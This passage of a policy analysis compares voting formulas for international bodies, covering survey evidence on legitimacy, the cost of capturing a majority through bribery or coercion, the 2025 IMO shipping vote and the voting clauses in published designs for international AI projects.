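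Elites' confidence in an international institution seems to depend less on their own country's influence in it than on whether they think it is democratic, effective and fair. *The Legitimacy of International Institutions among Rising and Established Powers*, by Tallberg and Verhaegen, uses interviews conducted between 2017 and 2019 with 722 political and societal leaders in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia, South Africa and the United States, who rated their confidence in eight institutions. Their confidence matched their countries' formal representation well for the International Criminal Court, moderately for four institutions including the IMF, and poorly for the UN Security Council, the G20 and the World Trade Organization. Leaders who thought their state had more influence in an institution did not regard it as more legitimate.

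These results are compatible with the IMF experiments, which described a gain for developing countries in general. Argentina's own share of IMF votes had fallen slightly in the reform. People may want a fair distribution of votes more than a larger share for their own country.

Self-interest still matters when people choose between specific designs. In *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera asked people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States to choose between imaginary versions of the UN that differed in nine features, including how countries would share the votes. Preferences varied with whether a reform would increase or reduce the influence of the respondent's country. Good Authority's *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*, which describes the same 2019 survey of 7,610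 people, reports that Chinese, Russian and American respondents tended to support their own governments' vetoes, while people in Argentina, India and Spain disliked the present arrangement.

Respondents in the same survey, Democracy Without Borders' *International survey* (2022), preferred a directly elected second chamber to one made up of national parliamentarians, and preferred either of these to the present UN. The least popular option in all six countries was to make decisions binding only on states that chose to accept them, so many people appear willing to let an international body overrule governments.

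In 2024 Custer and colleagues compared how votes and other features of an aid organisation affect confidence in its decision-making. They showed two imaginary organisations to officials, civil society leaders, academics and others in 148 low- and middle-income countries and territories, and asked them to rate their confidence in each from 1 to 5. Only about 4 per cent of those invited answered, or 2,083 people, though the analysis adjusts for the low response rate. The table shows how much each feature added to respondents' confidence.

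| Feature | Added confidence |
|---|---|
| A seat on the board, with fewer votes than powerful members | 0.13 |
| A seat on the board, with equal votes | about 0.26 |
| Publishing information about projects | 0.34 |
| A duty to investigate complaints about rights violations | 0.36 |
| Consulting affected people or civil society | about 0.39 |

Respondents rated an organisation about 0.13 points lower when powerful members had more votes than when all members had equal votes. Consulting people raised the rating by about three times as much. Government officials had stronger views about votes than other respondents. When the same respondents rated 23 real organisations, those with weighted voting scored neither higher nor lower than the rest. Only the participation of outsiders was clearly linked to higher ratings. Respondents may not know the voting rules of the organisations they deal with,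 or may judge the organisations by other things.

Neither Custer and colleagues nor McDowell and colleagues tested discounted population. They told respondents that some members had more votes or more power than others, but not that the votes followed a square root or any other formula. The phrase "fewer votes than powerful members" also suggests an advantage based on wealth or strength. People might object less to inequality based on population, or more if they live in a small country, and these experiments do not show which.

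Other research also finds that acceptance depends on more than votes. *Who performs better?* (Panke, Polat and Hohlstein, 2022) compares 49 international organisations using a survey. Respondents considered regional organisations more legitimate than global ones, and gave more legitimacy to organisations that let non-state actors take part in decision-making. Independent secretariats made organisations seem better at solving problems. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports a survey experiment in four countries, in which both procedures and performance affected whether people considered an organisation legitimate. A fair voting rule is therefore unlikely to win acceptance for a body that achieves little, and a body with unequal votes can gain support by consulting the people its decisions affect.

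## How discounting changes the cost of capture

A body is captured when a state, coalition or industry controls its decisions against the purpose for which its members set it up. A government that wins votes by persuading other members has not captured the body, even if it wins often. The table lists five routes to capture and how far a voting formula can affect each.

| Route | How it works | What the formula can change |
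|---|---|---|
| Domination by one state | One member has enough votes to pass or block what it likes | Whether this is possible at all |
| Standing coalition | Several members agree in advance to vote together | How many members the coalition needs, and which |
| Bought or coerced votes | A state or company pays or threatens governments | Which governments are worth approaching, and the total cost |
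| Industry influence on delegates | Companies advise, employ or join national delegations | Only which delegations are worth influencing |
| Control of the secretariat | A state or industry controls the staff who draft proposals and collect data | Little beyond the vote that appoints or dismisses the head |

Industry can have strong influence under any voting formula, because the formula does not determine who sits in each delegation. InfluenceMap, a research group that tracks corporate lobbying, reported in 2017 that 31 per cent of the national delegations at a meeting of the International Maritime Organization's environment committee included representatives of business interests.

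### The price of a majority

A hypothetical body has 52 states. Two large states have 900 million people each, ten middle-sized states have 100 million each, and forty small states have 9 million each. Under the square root rule, a large state has 30 votes, a middle-sized state 10 and a small state 3. Someone wants to buy a simple majority for a proposal that every other government would oppose unless paid. If a government's price is one unit per million people in its country, a large state costs 900 units and a small state 9.

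| | Equal votes | Square root | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | 27 of 52 | 141 of 280 | 1,581 of 3,160 |
| Price per vote, giant | 900 | 30 | 1 |
| Price per vote, small state | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Cheapest majority for an outsider | 243 | 633 | 1,581 |
| Cheapest majority for one giant | 234 | 333 | 681 |
| Cheapest majority for both giants together | 225 | 243 | 0 |

With equal votes, an outsider can buy a majority with only 27 small states, at 8 per cent of the cost of buying all 52 members. Under the square root rule, the outsider needs 37 small states and three middle-sized ones, which raises the cost to 20 per cent of the total. With proportional votes, a majority costs half the total.

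Proportional voting makes capture most expensive for an outsider, but the two giants together hold 57 per cent of the votes and can pass anything without paying. Under the square root rule, they hold only 21 per cent and must win over 27 small states. Discounting therefore makes it harder for the giants to dominate, but it does so by giving more weight to governments that cost less to capture. Under the square root rule, a small state's vote costs a tenth as much as a giant's.

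These results depend on how fast prices rise with population. If votes grow as N^a and prices as N^b, the price per vote grows as N^(b−a), so votes from small states are cheaper only if b is larger than a. Suppose instead that prices follow the square root of population, so that the three kinds of state cost 30, 10 and 3 units. An outsider would then pay 81 units for a majority under equal votes, 141 under square-root votes and only 60 under proportional votes, where buying the two largest states would be enough.

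No voting formula can make a simple majority cost much more than half of what it would cost to buy every member. If the members are split into two groups with the same total cost, one group must have at least half the votes. A formula that makes votes proportional to members' prices reaches this limit, since half the votes then cost half the total.

A designer worried only about bribery would therefore base each state's votes on the price of bribing it. But that price probably depends more on wealth than on population, because a given sum matters more to a poor government. Luxembourg would probably cost more to bribe than Malawi, which has about 30 times as many people. Weighting votes by national income would make them harder to buy, but it would also make it easier for a few rich states to dominate the organisation.

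A buyer might also pay much less than the amounts in the table. Ernesto Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* (2007) analyses a buyer who promises each voter a large sum if that voter's support is decisive and a token sum if it is not. Accepting is then the best choice for every government, whatever the others do. If all 52 accept, no single vote is decisive and the buyer owes only the token sums. The scheme works under all three formulas, but the buyer must be able to see how each member votes. It is also less likely to work on governments that care how their vote looks at home.

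### Caps, higher quotas and double majorities

Founders can make a majority harder to buy by changing other parts of the rule. The next table shows what an outsider would pay to pass a proposal that all members oppose, or to block one that all members support, if each member's price is again proportional to its population.

| Rule | Price of passing | Price of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Square root, simple majority | 633 | 560 |
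| Square root, no member above 10 votes | 433 | 360 |
| Square root, two-thirds quota | 1,051 | 288 |
| Majority of states and majority of population | 1,588 | 234 |

Passing a proposal costs the most under a double majority, because the buyer needs at least 27 states that together contain more than half the population. But an outsider can block a proposal by buying 26 small states, even if the other 26 members contain more than 90 per cent of the people. A two-thirds quota has the same drawback in a milder form. It also makes blocking easier for the giants, who would have to spend 108 units on allies instead of 243.

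The cap makes both passing and blocking a decision cheaper for an outsider, because small states have a larger share of the remaining votes. But it raises the price of blocking for the largest members from 243 units to 306. A cap therefore suits founders who fear the largest members more than they fear bribery.

How much cheap blocking matters depends on what happens if the body does nothing. A company that is free to act until members adopt a regulation only has to buy enough votes to block it, while a company that needs the body's permission first has to buy a majority.

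### What votes have cost

The UN Security Council offers some of the best evidence on the price of votes, because its temporary members serve for two years and then leave. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) found that a country's aid from the United States rises by 59 per cent when it takes a temporary seat, and its aid from the UN by 8 per cent. For a typical developing country, the extra American aid came to about $16 million a year. The United States can block a resolution alone with its veto, but it needs eight other votes to pass one.

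Mother Jones' *Foreign Aid Used to Manipulate U.N. Votes* reports two further results that make an innocent explanation less likely. Aid fell back to its old level as soon as a country's term ended, which would be odd if the seat had simply drawn attention to the country's needs. When the Council was very active, annual aid to developing countries with temporary seats rose by 166 per cent. Most of the gain in direct UN aid came through UNICEF, the UN children's agency, where the United States has considerable influence.

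The IMF also seems to treat Council members better. In *Global Horse Trading* (2008), Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland used data on 197 countries from 1951 to 2004 and found that temporary members were more likely to take part in IMF programmes, after allowing for economic and political differences. In later work on up to 314 IMF arrangements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008, they found that Council members received about 30 per cent fewer policy conditions. Their *Development Aid and International Politics* (2009) found that temporary members also received more World Bank projects, though not larger loans.

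These studies measure what countries received, not whether they changed their votes. Some of the money may have rewarded governments that would have voted the same way anyway. But the timing is hard to explain unless donors valued the votes. The IMF results also suggest that large shareholders can use their weighted votes in one organisation to reward countries for their votes in another, where votes are equal. No voting formula for a single body can prevent this.

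Randall Stone, a political scientist, explains in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that formal rules govern the IMF's ordinary business, but the United States can intervene informally when its important interests are at stake, for example by pressing staff to go easy on an ally. Other members tolerate this, as long as it does not happen too often, because they want the United States to stay involved. In Stone's account, a leading state may accept fewer formal votes than its strength would command because it has this informal influence. Discounting a powerful state's votes could therefore push more of its influence into private dealings with the secretariat, where other members would find it harder to see.

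The International Whaling Commission shows how a state can benefit from recruiting small members when every member has an equal vote. From the 1990s, several small Caribbean and Pacific states that received Japanese aid joined the Commission and voted with Japan for whaling. In 2001 Masayuki Komatsu, a Japanese fisheries official, described aid as a way to win support, though Japan's government denied buying votes. In 2006 the pro-whaling side passed a declaration against the ban on commercial whaling by 33 votes to 32. The ban stayed in place because lifting it requires three-quarters of the votes.

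Six eastern Caribbean states that often voted with Japan had about 600,000 people between them, but they had six votes in the Commission to Germany's one. Under the square root rule, they would together have had only about a fifth of Germany's votes. Recruiting microstates gains a larger share of the vote under discounting than under proportional voting, but a far smaller share than under one state, one vote.

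### The shipping vote of October 2025

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency that regulates shipping, and each of its 176 members has one vote. In April 2025 its environment committee approved the Net-Zero Framework, which would set a standard for ships' fuel and charge ships for greenhouse gas emissions above a limit. According to gCaptain's *IMO Delays Adoption of Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*, 63 countries voted for it and 16 oil-producing states voted against. Governments were due to adopt it formally that October.

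The United States set out to stop the shipping rules. Friedman, Bearak and Smialek interviewed nine American, European and developing-country diplomats involved in the talks for *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*. The diplomats said American officials told an Asian ambassador that his country's sailors could not go ashore at American ports if he voted for the plan, and told Caribbean diplomats that they could be barred from the United States. They said the Americans used the most forceful language with smaller or less powerful countries. European negotiators also reported personal threats, according to E&E News' *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules*.

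The US government denied making personal threats but acknowledged derailing the deal. It had also publicly threatened visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions. Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, told AFP in an interview carried by SpaceDaily that he had never experienced such a meeting in 28 years at the organisation.

The opponents could delay the framework without defeating it in a vote. On 17 October, just after Brazil had asked for a vote on adoption, Saudi Arabia called for a roll-call vote on adjourning the meeting for a year. Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation*, an environmental group's account, explains that under the IMO's rules a procedural motion takes precedence over a substantive one. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight delegations absent, according to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt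 Net-Zero Framework*. It would have failed if five of the 57 had voted against it.

Pressure was probably not the only cause. Researchers at University College London, quoted in India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*, call American and Saudi pressure central but say the full explanation is hard to separate into parts. Some governments that changed position were also neither small nor weak. Marine Link's *UN Shipping Agency Votes to Postpone Carbon Price Decision for a Year* (2025) reports that China, which had supported the charge in April, voted for the delay, while Japan, South Korea, Greece and Cyprus abstained. S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025) also lists India and Panama as April supporters that backed the Saudi motion.

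Weighting votes by population would therefore not have saved the framework. If votes were proportional to population, China and India could together have blocked any decision that needed a two-thirds majority. They would have about 9 per cent of the votes in a body of all UN members that used square root weights. Discounting would have made the result depend less on those two governments and more on the smaller states that the United States was threatening.

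The IMO already uses a vote weighted by the tonnage of the ships registered in each country. According to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*, states with more than half of registered tonnage can overturn a decision by objecting in writing. CIMAC reports that some delegations wanted to go further and have the framework's rules take effect only after two-thirds of the participating governments, with at least half of world tonnage, had formally accepted them. A government that did not respond would then count against the rules instead of for them.

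Tonnage is a risky basis for votes because shipowners choose where to register. Liberia has fewer than six million people but one of the world's largest registered fleets, and a private company based in Virginia runs its registry. Liberia and Panama both sided with the United States in the spring 2026 talks, according to *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (Schuler, 2026). A government that depends on registration fees has a reason to listen to shipowners, and it gains weight as they register more ships there.

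Support for the framework partly recovered at those talks. World Ports' *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework* reports a count by the London researchers in which 59 governments accepted the original text as the basis for further work. Five of them had voted for the delay, and ten had abstained or taken no position. Only two governments had moved from opposing the delay to opposing the framework. The US State Department nevertheless declared success because the committee had agreed to consider alternatives without a carbon charge (*U.S. Coalition Fractures Support For The IMO Global Carbon Tax*, by department spokesman Pigott, 2026).

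The committee was due to hold the postponed vote on 4 December 2026 but continued negotiating that day, as Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) had reported it would. Dominguez said forcing a decision that damaged unity could make the rules harder to carry out (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Governments will instead negotiate a new text in April 2027. Its rules could take effect in 2029, two years later than first planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

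Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the new outline as weaker in several ways. The outline replaces two sets of emissions targets with a single set that would split in two at an unspecified date. It would also let shipping companies meet their obligations by investing in projects that might earn them a profit, an idea from a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Tuvalu has said it may take the dispute to the International Court of Justice.

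The opponents needed a majority for only one procedural vote. The resulting delay gave them another year to bargain over a text that 63 countries had already approved.

### Secret ballots, fixed terms and automatic reweighting

A secret ballot is the most direct remedy for bought and coerced votes, since nobody can reliably reward or punish a vote they cannot see. It would also defeat Dal Bó's scheme, which depends on knowing whose vote was decisive. The IMO voted by roll call, and a secret ballot would have protected a Caribbean delegate who wanted to vote against the delay.

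Secret ballots have serious drawbacks, however. Citizens could not find out how their government had voted, and a minister could not be sure that a delegate had followed instructions. Japan repeatedly proposed secret ballots in the Whaling Commission, arguing that they would protect small states from pressure by campaigners. Opponents of whaling suspected that secrecy would instead protect governments that had sold their votes. Secret ballots also do not prevent threats to punish a government for sponsoring a proposal or speaking in its favour.

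Weighted votes make secrecy harder to keep, because the total can reveal how members voted. In the 1958 Council of the European Economic Community, an odd total in favour would have meant that Luxembourg, the only member with an odd number of votes, had voted yes. A body with square root weights would have this problem more often, since nearly every member would have a different number of votes. The body could announce only whether a proposal had passed, but members would then have to trust whoever counted the votes.

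Fixed terms on the Security Council force a buyer to start again with new members every two years, but they have not stopped donors from paying. A temporary member also knows exactly how long its vote will be valuable. Longer terms would give buyers more for their money, while shorter ones would leave delegates less experienced and more dependent on the secretariat.

Fixed terms are more useful for the head of a secretariat, because a director who cannot serve a second term has no need to please member states to win one. But the term must also be hard to cut short. In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove José Bustani, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, about a year into his second term. Member states, which each have one vote, dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he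 did not get the job back. Requiring an independent panel to find misconduct before any vote on dismissal would better protect a director.

Automatic reweighting deals with a slower kind of capture, in which states keep votes they would no longer receive under the original criteria because they can block any change. The EU Council avoids this by updating its population figures every year, while IMF members have to negotiate each realignment. But automatic updates need trustworthy data. A government could gain votes by inflating its census, and if votes depended on shipping tonnage, shipowners could shift votes between countries by registering their ships elsewhere. Population has the advantage of being harder to move than ships or money, provided that someone independent checks the count.

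None of these three remedies would stop a simple majority from postponing a decision that needs a larger majority to pass. Founders could require the same majority to postpone a decision as to pass it. The Saudi motion won 54 per cent of the votes cast, so it would have failed if it had needed two-thirds. Adopting the framework also takes two-thirds, though, which would have been 71 votes if the same 106 governments had voted on it. Even if all 49 governments that opposed the delay had voted for the framework, it would have been 22 votes short.

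## Voting rules in published designs for an AI body

Some published designs for an international AI body give votes to whoever pays for the project, some favour states with advanced AI, and some give every member the same number of votes. Most deal with voting in a paragraph or two, and several of these clauses would have results that were probably unintended. None of the clauses described here uses the square root of population or gives a regional bloc a discounted vote, although two of them give population a smaller role.

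### Votes for investors

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The plan borrows heavily from Intelsat. Its nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and members would agree to stop frontier training outside the project. Votes would follow equity, which the plan divides as follows:

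- 52 per cent for the United States;
- 15 per cent for the other eight founders together;
- 10 per cent for countries "in good standing", which includes non-members that refrain from unauthorised frontier training;
- 23 per cent for sale in stages to other countries and to companies.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could settle them alone, regardless of how other members voted. According to the notes to a forum copy of the plan, *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, this underrepresents most of the world's people but may still be the best feasible arrangement if the project needs the United States and the United States would not accept less.

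Major decisions, such as what values to build into the AI and when to deploy it, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The two-thirds requirement protects the other members less than it seems to, because companies can buy equity but cannot vote, so their purchases reduce the total number of votes and raise the American share of them. It is unclear from the plan whether the 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing carries votes.

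| Part of the 23% that countries buy | US share of votes if the reserve votes | US share if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| Half | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| None | 67.5% | 77.6% |

If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would have at least 52 of 77 votes, just over two-thirds. The same would be true on the project's first day, before anyone had bought any of the 23 per cent. If the reserve did not vote, the United States would have two-thirds on its own unless other countries bought more than 11 of the 23 points.

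In those cases only the founders' clause would restrain the United States, which would need the support of five of the other eight founders for a major decision. On the Penrose–Banzhaf index, the United States would be decisive in 93 of the 256 ways the other founders could vote, and each of the others in 35. Countries that joined later, including China, which Forethought wants to encourage to join, would have no power over major decisions.

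The draft treaty in the plan's appendix omits the founders' clause. Major decisions, which include amending the treaty, enforcing it and rejecting applicants, require only two-thirds of "vote share". If the United States held 52 of 77 votes, it could make all of these decisions alone. The draft also says that the AI should not be loyal to any single country, but the same two-thirds majority sets the detailed constraints on the AI's values.

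"Vote share" could instead mean a share of all equity, including the part that cannot vote. Then the United States would always need another 14.7 percentage points. But if companies held the 23 per cent and the reserve did not vote, the founders would have only 67 points, just above the 66.7 required, and any founder with more than a third of a point could block a major decision. Depending on how the treaty's phrase is read, it could therefore let one country decide everything or require near-unanimity among nine. Intelsat's early rule, which required a fixed margin of votes beyond the largest member's own, would avoid the problem because the United States would need partners however much equity companies bought.

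The treaty is meant to be temporary. Members would agree on permanent arrangements within five years after AGI is developed or by 2045, whichever came first. Unlike Intelsat's European members, the other founders could not count on a stronger bargaining position later, because the United States might by then have AGI running in data centres on its own territory.

The 10 per cent reserve is the part of the plan closest to population discounting. Half is divided equally among countries and half in proportion to population. If all 193 UN members were in good standing, India would get about 0.92 per cent of the equity and Malta 0.026 per cent. This ratio of 35 to 1 is a steeper discount than the square root rule's 52 to 1. But a country needs more than 1 per cent of the project's investment for a place on its board, so even India's share of the reserve would not be enough by itself.

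*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, proposes developing AGI through a company whose shares people and governments around the world can buy. Governments would vote only as shareholders. One version is an American corporation with several classes of shares, for example one with one vote per share and another with ten. If these were the only voting shares, holders of the ten-vote class would control a majority of votes with just over 9 per cent of the shares, and two-thirds with about 17 per cent. Votes would not depend on population, and people in poor countries would have only the votes they could afford. The American government would also have power over the company that shareholders could not outvote, because it would write the laws under which the company operated.

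### Votes for technology and population

*Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposes a UN body that would ban unauthorised AGI development and run a joint research programme. The body's General Assembly would sort states into three tiers. States in the first tier, which have advanced AI, would get 100 votes each, plus more for their technological contributions. Those in the second would get 50 each, plus more for population, and those in the third would get 25. Companies and civil society groups would share 200 votes.

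The clause does not specify how many states belong in each tier or how many extra votes a state would receive for a given contribution or population. The table shows the number of basic votes under one possible division of the 193 UN members into tiers.

| Group | Members | Basic votes each | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 13.7% |
| Tier 2 | 60 | 50 | 3,000 | 41.2% |
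| Tier 3 | 123 | 25 | 3,075 | 42.3% |
| Companies and civil society | – | – | 200 | 2.7% |

With basic votes alone, the United States and China would have 1.4 per cent each. The ten leading states would need an average of more than 200 extra votes each, or twice their basic allowance, to hold the third of the votes needed to block an important decision. Control of the organisation would therefore depend on the extra votes, which the design leaves unspecified.

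Population counts only in the middle tier. The rule there discounts population by giving each country a fixed number of votes plus a number proportional to its population, but it has odd effects at the boundaries between tiers. If Nigeria were in the third tier, it would have the same 25 votes as Tuvalu. A populous country could also lose votes by moving up to the first tier. If India started in the second tier and each ten million people earned one vote, it would have 196 votes. If it then developed advanced AI and moved up, it would lose the 146 votes for its population and would need 96 votes for technology to keep the same total.

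The limit on coalitions is a more serious problem. Important decisions need two-thirds of all weighted votes and procedural ones need a simple majority, but no member "or coalition" may exercise more than 40 per cent. If a coalition is any group of members that vote the same way, neither kind of decision could pass.

Reducing an oversized coalition's votes does not keep every coalition within the limit. Suppose members with 60 of 100 votes support a proposal and the other 40 votes oppose it. If officials count only 40 of the supporters' votes, the result is a tie. If the limit is instead 40 per cent of the votes actually counted, officials must reduce the supporters' 60 votes to about 27, and the minority wins. The minority would then have 60 per cent of the counted votes and would exceed the limit itself.

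Christoph probably means to restrict standing alliances, not states that merely happen to agree. Someone would then have to decide which states were allies, and states could avoid the limit by coordinating in private. A limit on single members would be much easier to apply. But a member with 40 per cent of the votes could block anything that needed two-thirds, so preventing this would take a limit of a third or less.

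The 200 votes for companies and civil society would matter little in a body with 193 states, but much more in a small one. If five states joined in the first tier, ten in the second and five in the third, the 200 votes would be 15 per cent of the basic total. Some of those votes would belong to companies that the organisation was supposed to regulate. Forethought avoids this by letting companies invest without voting, but this raises the largest state's share of the votes.

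*Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI*, published in 2024 for a campaign called the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, proposes that an assembly write the treaty, with votes weighted by population and GDP, at least initially. The first seven states and AI companies to join would agree on an initial version of the assembly's rules. The campaign was inspired by the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

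The proposal gives no formula for combining population and GDP. If the assembly averaged each state's share of the two, China would have about 17 per cent of the votes, the United States 15 and India 11. Neither measure would be discounted, so small states would have almost no votes. Tuvalu would have about one in a million. The first seven members would have good reason to choose a formula that suited them. Those seven might not include the United States or China, whose participation the campaign considers crucial for safety.

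*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. If an AI body allocated votes in proportion to compute, the United States alone could pass any measure that needed a two-thirds majority.

Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership without either leading power. Countries with substantial AI talent and data centres, but not enough to compete alone, would pool them to build their own frontier models. The blueprint has no voting clause. It recommends that member states oversee the partnership while its appointed leaders run it with some independence, and it warns against slow decisions by consensus. Leaving the details to the founders is more reasonable here than in a project dominated by one country, because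 no partner would start with half the resources. But the partners would still have to decide whether to base votes on money, compute or population, and each choice would favour some of them.

### Equal votes

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. A draft treaty on the book's website would create an agency to prevent this. Every party would have one vote in the agency's annual conference. An Executive Council of 15, with seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, would make most of the decisions that matter day to day.

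The Executive Council closely resembles the Security Council, except that no member has a veto. Each member has one vote, and a simple majority is enough to order a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a site they suspect of breaking the rules. The United States and China could both vote against an inspection and lose by 13 votes to 2. This makes the agency harder for a powerful state to obstruct, but it gives the two countries with the most advanced AI a strong reason not to join.

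The council's quorum weakens the majority rule. Ten members must be present, so any six can stop a meeting by staying away, while voting down a proposal takes eight if everyone attends. The five permanent members would need only one ally to prevent an inspection by staying away. The draft also does not specify whether an inspection needs a majority of the whole council, which is eight votes, or only of the members present, which is six votes when ten attend. Counting absent members as part of the quorum, or lowering the quorum for inspections, would remove most of the incentive to stay away.

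Under the draft, if delay would pose a security risk, the agency's director-general can immediately change the limits on training and on clusters of chips without first holding a vote. The changes lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. If the council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, it decides by a majority of members present and voting. The council can also recall the director-general by a two-thirds majority, without an independent finding of misconduct, so a director-general who tightened the limits on powerful members might soon be removed.

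Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded and Soares leads, seek the same ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They would put the United States and China in charge as the initial members of an Executive Council, which could later admit other states with significant power or influence over AI development. They prefer a small council because fewer governments would have to agree to change the rules.

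With two equal members, any majority requires both, so each has a veto whatever voting rule the treaty contains. If a third member joined under majority rule, it could side with either power to outvote the other, so both would probably insist on keeping their vetoes as the council grew. The two countries have about 21 per cent of the world's people, and the coalition could sanction states that refused to follow rules they had no vote on.

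A deadlock between the two governments would also gradually weaken the ban. The agreement would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a measure of the total calculation used, and require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. But better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same amount of calculation, so increasingly capable models would become legal if the council could not agree to lower the limits. The agreement would restrict research on algorithms to slow this down, but the two governments would have to agree on those restrictions too.

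Unlike these proposals, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has a signed agreement. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) reports that states signed it in Shanghai on 16 July. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* reports that the number of signatories has since risen from 29 to 38. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes the organisation's first summit, held in Beijing.

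According to Sytnik's *Интеллектуальное большинство*, each member has one vote in WAICO's council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. If all 38 signatories became members and voted, 26 could pass a decision and 13 could block one. China would have 2.6 per cent of the votes, the same as the smallest member.

China gives up little by accepting equal votes, because WAICO coordinates standards, training and joint projects for civilian AI and does not control anyone's chips or training runs. China also has other ways to influence it. The headquarters is in Shanghai, and Sytnik points out that the agreement neither limits how much of the budget one donor can provide nor requires a public register of donations. The agreement also creates no permanent independent body of technical experts, so the secretariat's view of a proposed standard could go largely unchallenged.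 India has not joined so far, even though its vote would equal China's, which suggests that an equal vote is not enough to persuade it. Sytnik thinks India might join if members had real influence over decisions.

### Kill switches and split keys

Half of the data centres in Forethought's project would be in the United States, which could seize them rather than accept losing an important vote. The plan therefore adds two physical safeguards, but neither is in its draft treaty.

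One proposal is to give the leaders of all the founding members kill switches on the data centres. If any founder could use them alone, even a country with 1 or 2 per cent of the votes could veto the whole project. Using the switches would be too destructive for ordinary disagreements, but a credible threat to do so could still win concessions. A founder might also trigger a switch by mistake or under outside pressure. If each of the nine had a 1 per cent chance a year of triggering a switch wrongly, the chance of at least one doing so each year would be about 8.6 per cent. Requiring six founders to act together would nearly eliminate that risk, but the United States and three allies could then prevent a shutdown.

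*My favourite version of an international AGI project* says in its notes that the United States might refuse the kill switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own part of the project's chips and be able to destroy only those. A founder's power to do damage would then be proportional to its share of the hardware. But if the United States owned the half on its territory, the other eight founders could destroy no more than the remaining half, which could slow an American takeover of the project but not stop it.

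The other safeguard concerns the AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. (These are unrelated to voting weights.) The project would encrypt the model's weights and distribute parts among the founders, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. The notes suggest a method called Shamir's secret sharing.

Suppose, for example, that the secret is the number 7 and that any two of three states should be able to recover it. A trusted device chooses a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each state one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret. A state with only one point learns nothing useful, because lines through that point can cross the axis anywhere. For nine founders and a threshold of six, the device would use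 a more complicated curve that takes six points to determine. The secret would be a short key that unlocks the encrypted model.

Split keys enforce a voting rule without relying on members to obey it, but in this plan the rule they enforce differs from the treaty's. Each founder holds one part, so the United States has no more power over the keys than New Zealand. Under the treaty, the United States has 52 per cent of the votes and could block approval of a model's deployment, but any six of the other founders could still unlock the model without it. The designers could match the keys to the votes by giving the United States more parts, or by adding a second lock that only it could open. Either change would make the plan easier for the United States to accept but reduce the other founders' protection.

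Once the founders unlock a model to run it, whoever controls the computers may be able to copy it, so the lock is most useful before the first deployment. The lock also does not prevent a country from training another model in seized data centres. If four of the nine founders lost or withheld their parts of the key, the other five could not unlock the model.

Some founders would have power beyond their votes because of what they supply. Forethought suggests that countries in the semiconductor supply chain could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them if the United States pursued AGI alone. The Netherlands might have only about 1 per cent of the project's votes, but the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. The Netherlands would lose much of this influence once the United States had enough chips to finish the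 project.

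## A regional discounted vote for compute and frontier training

A treaty could divide the world into regional blocs and give each one a discounted vote on compute and frontier training. The following rule is an invented illustration that no government has proposed. It has eight blocs, each with one delegate, and 100 votes in all:

W = (P + C + 12.5) / 3.

P is a bloc's percentage share when each bloc is weighted by the square root of its population, and C is its percentage share when each is weighted by the square root of its compute. The last term gives each of the eight blocs an equal share.

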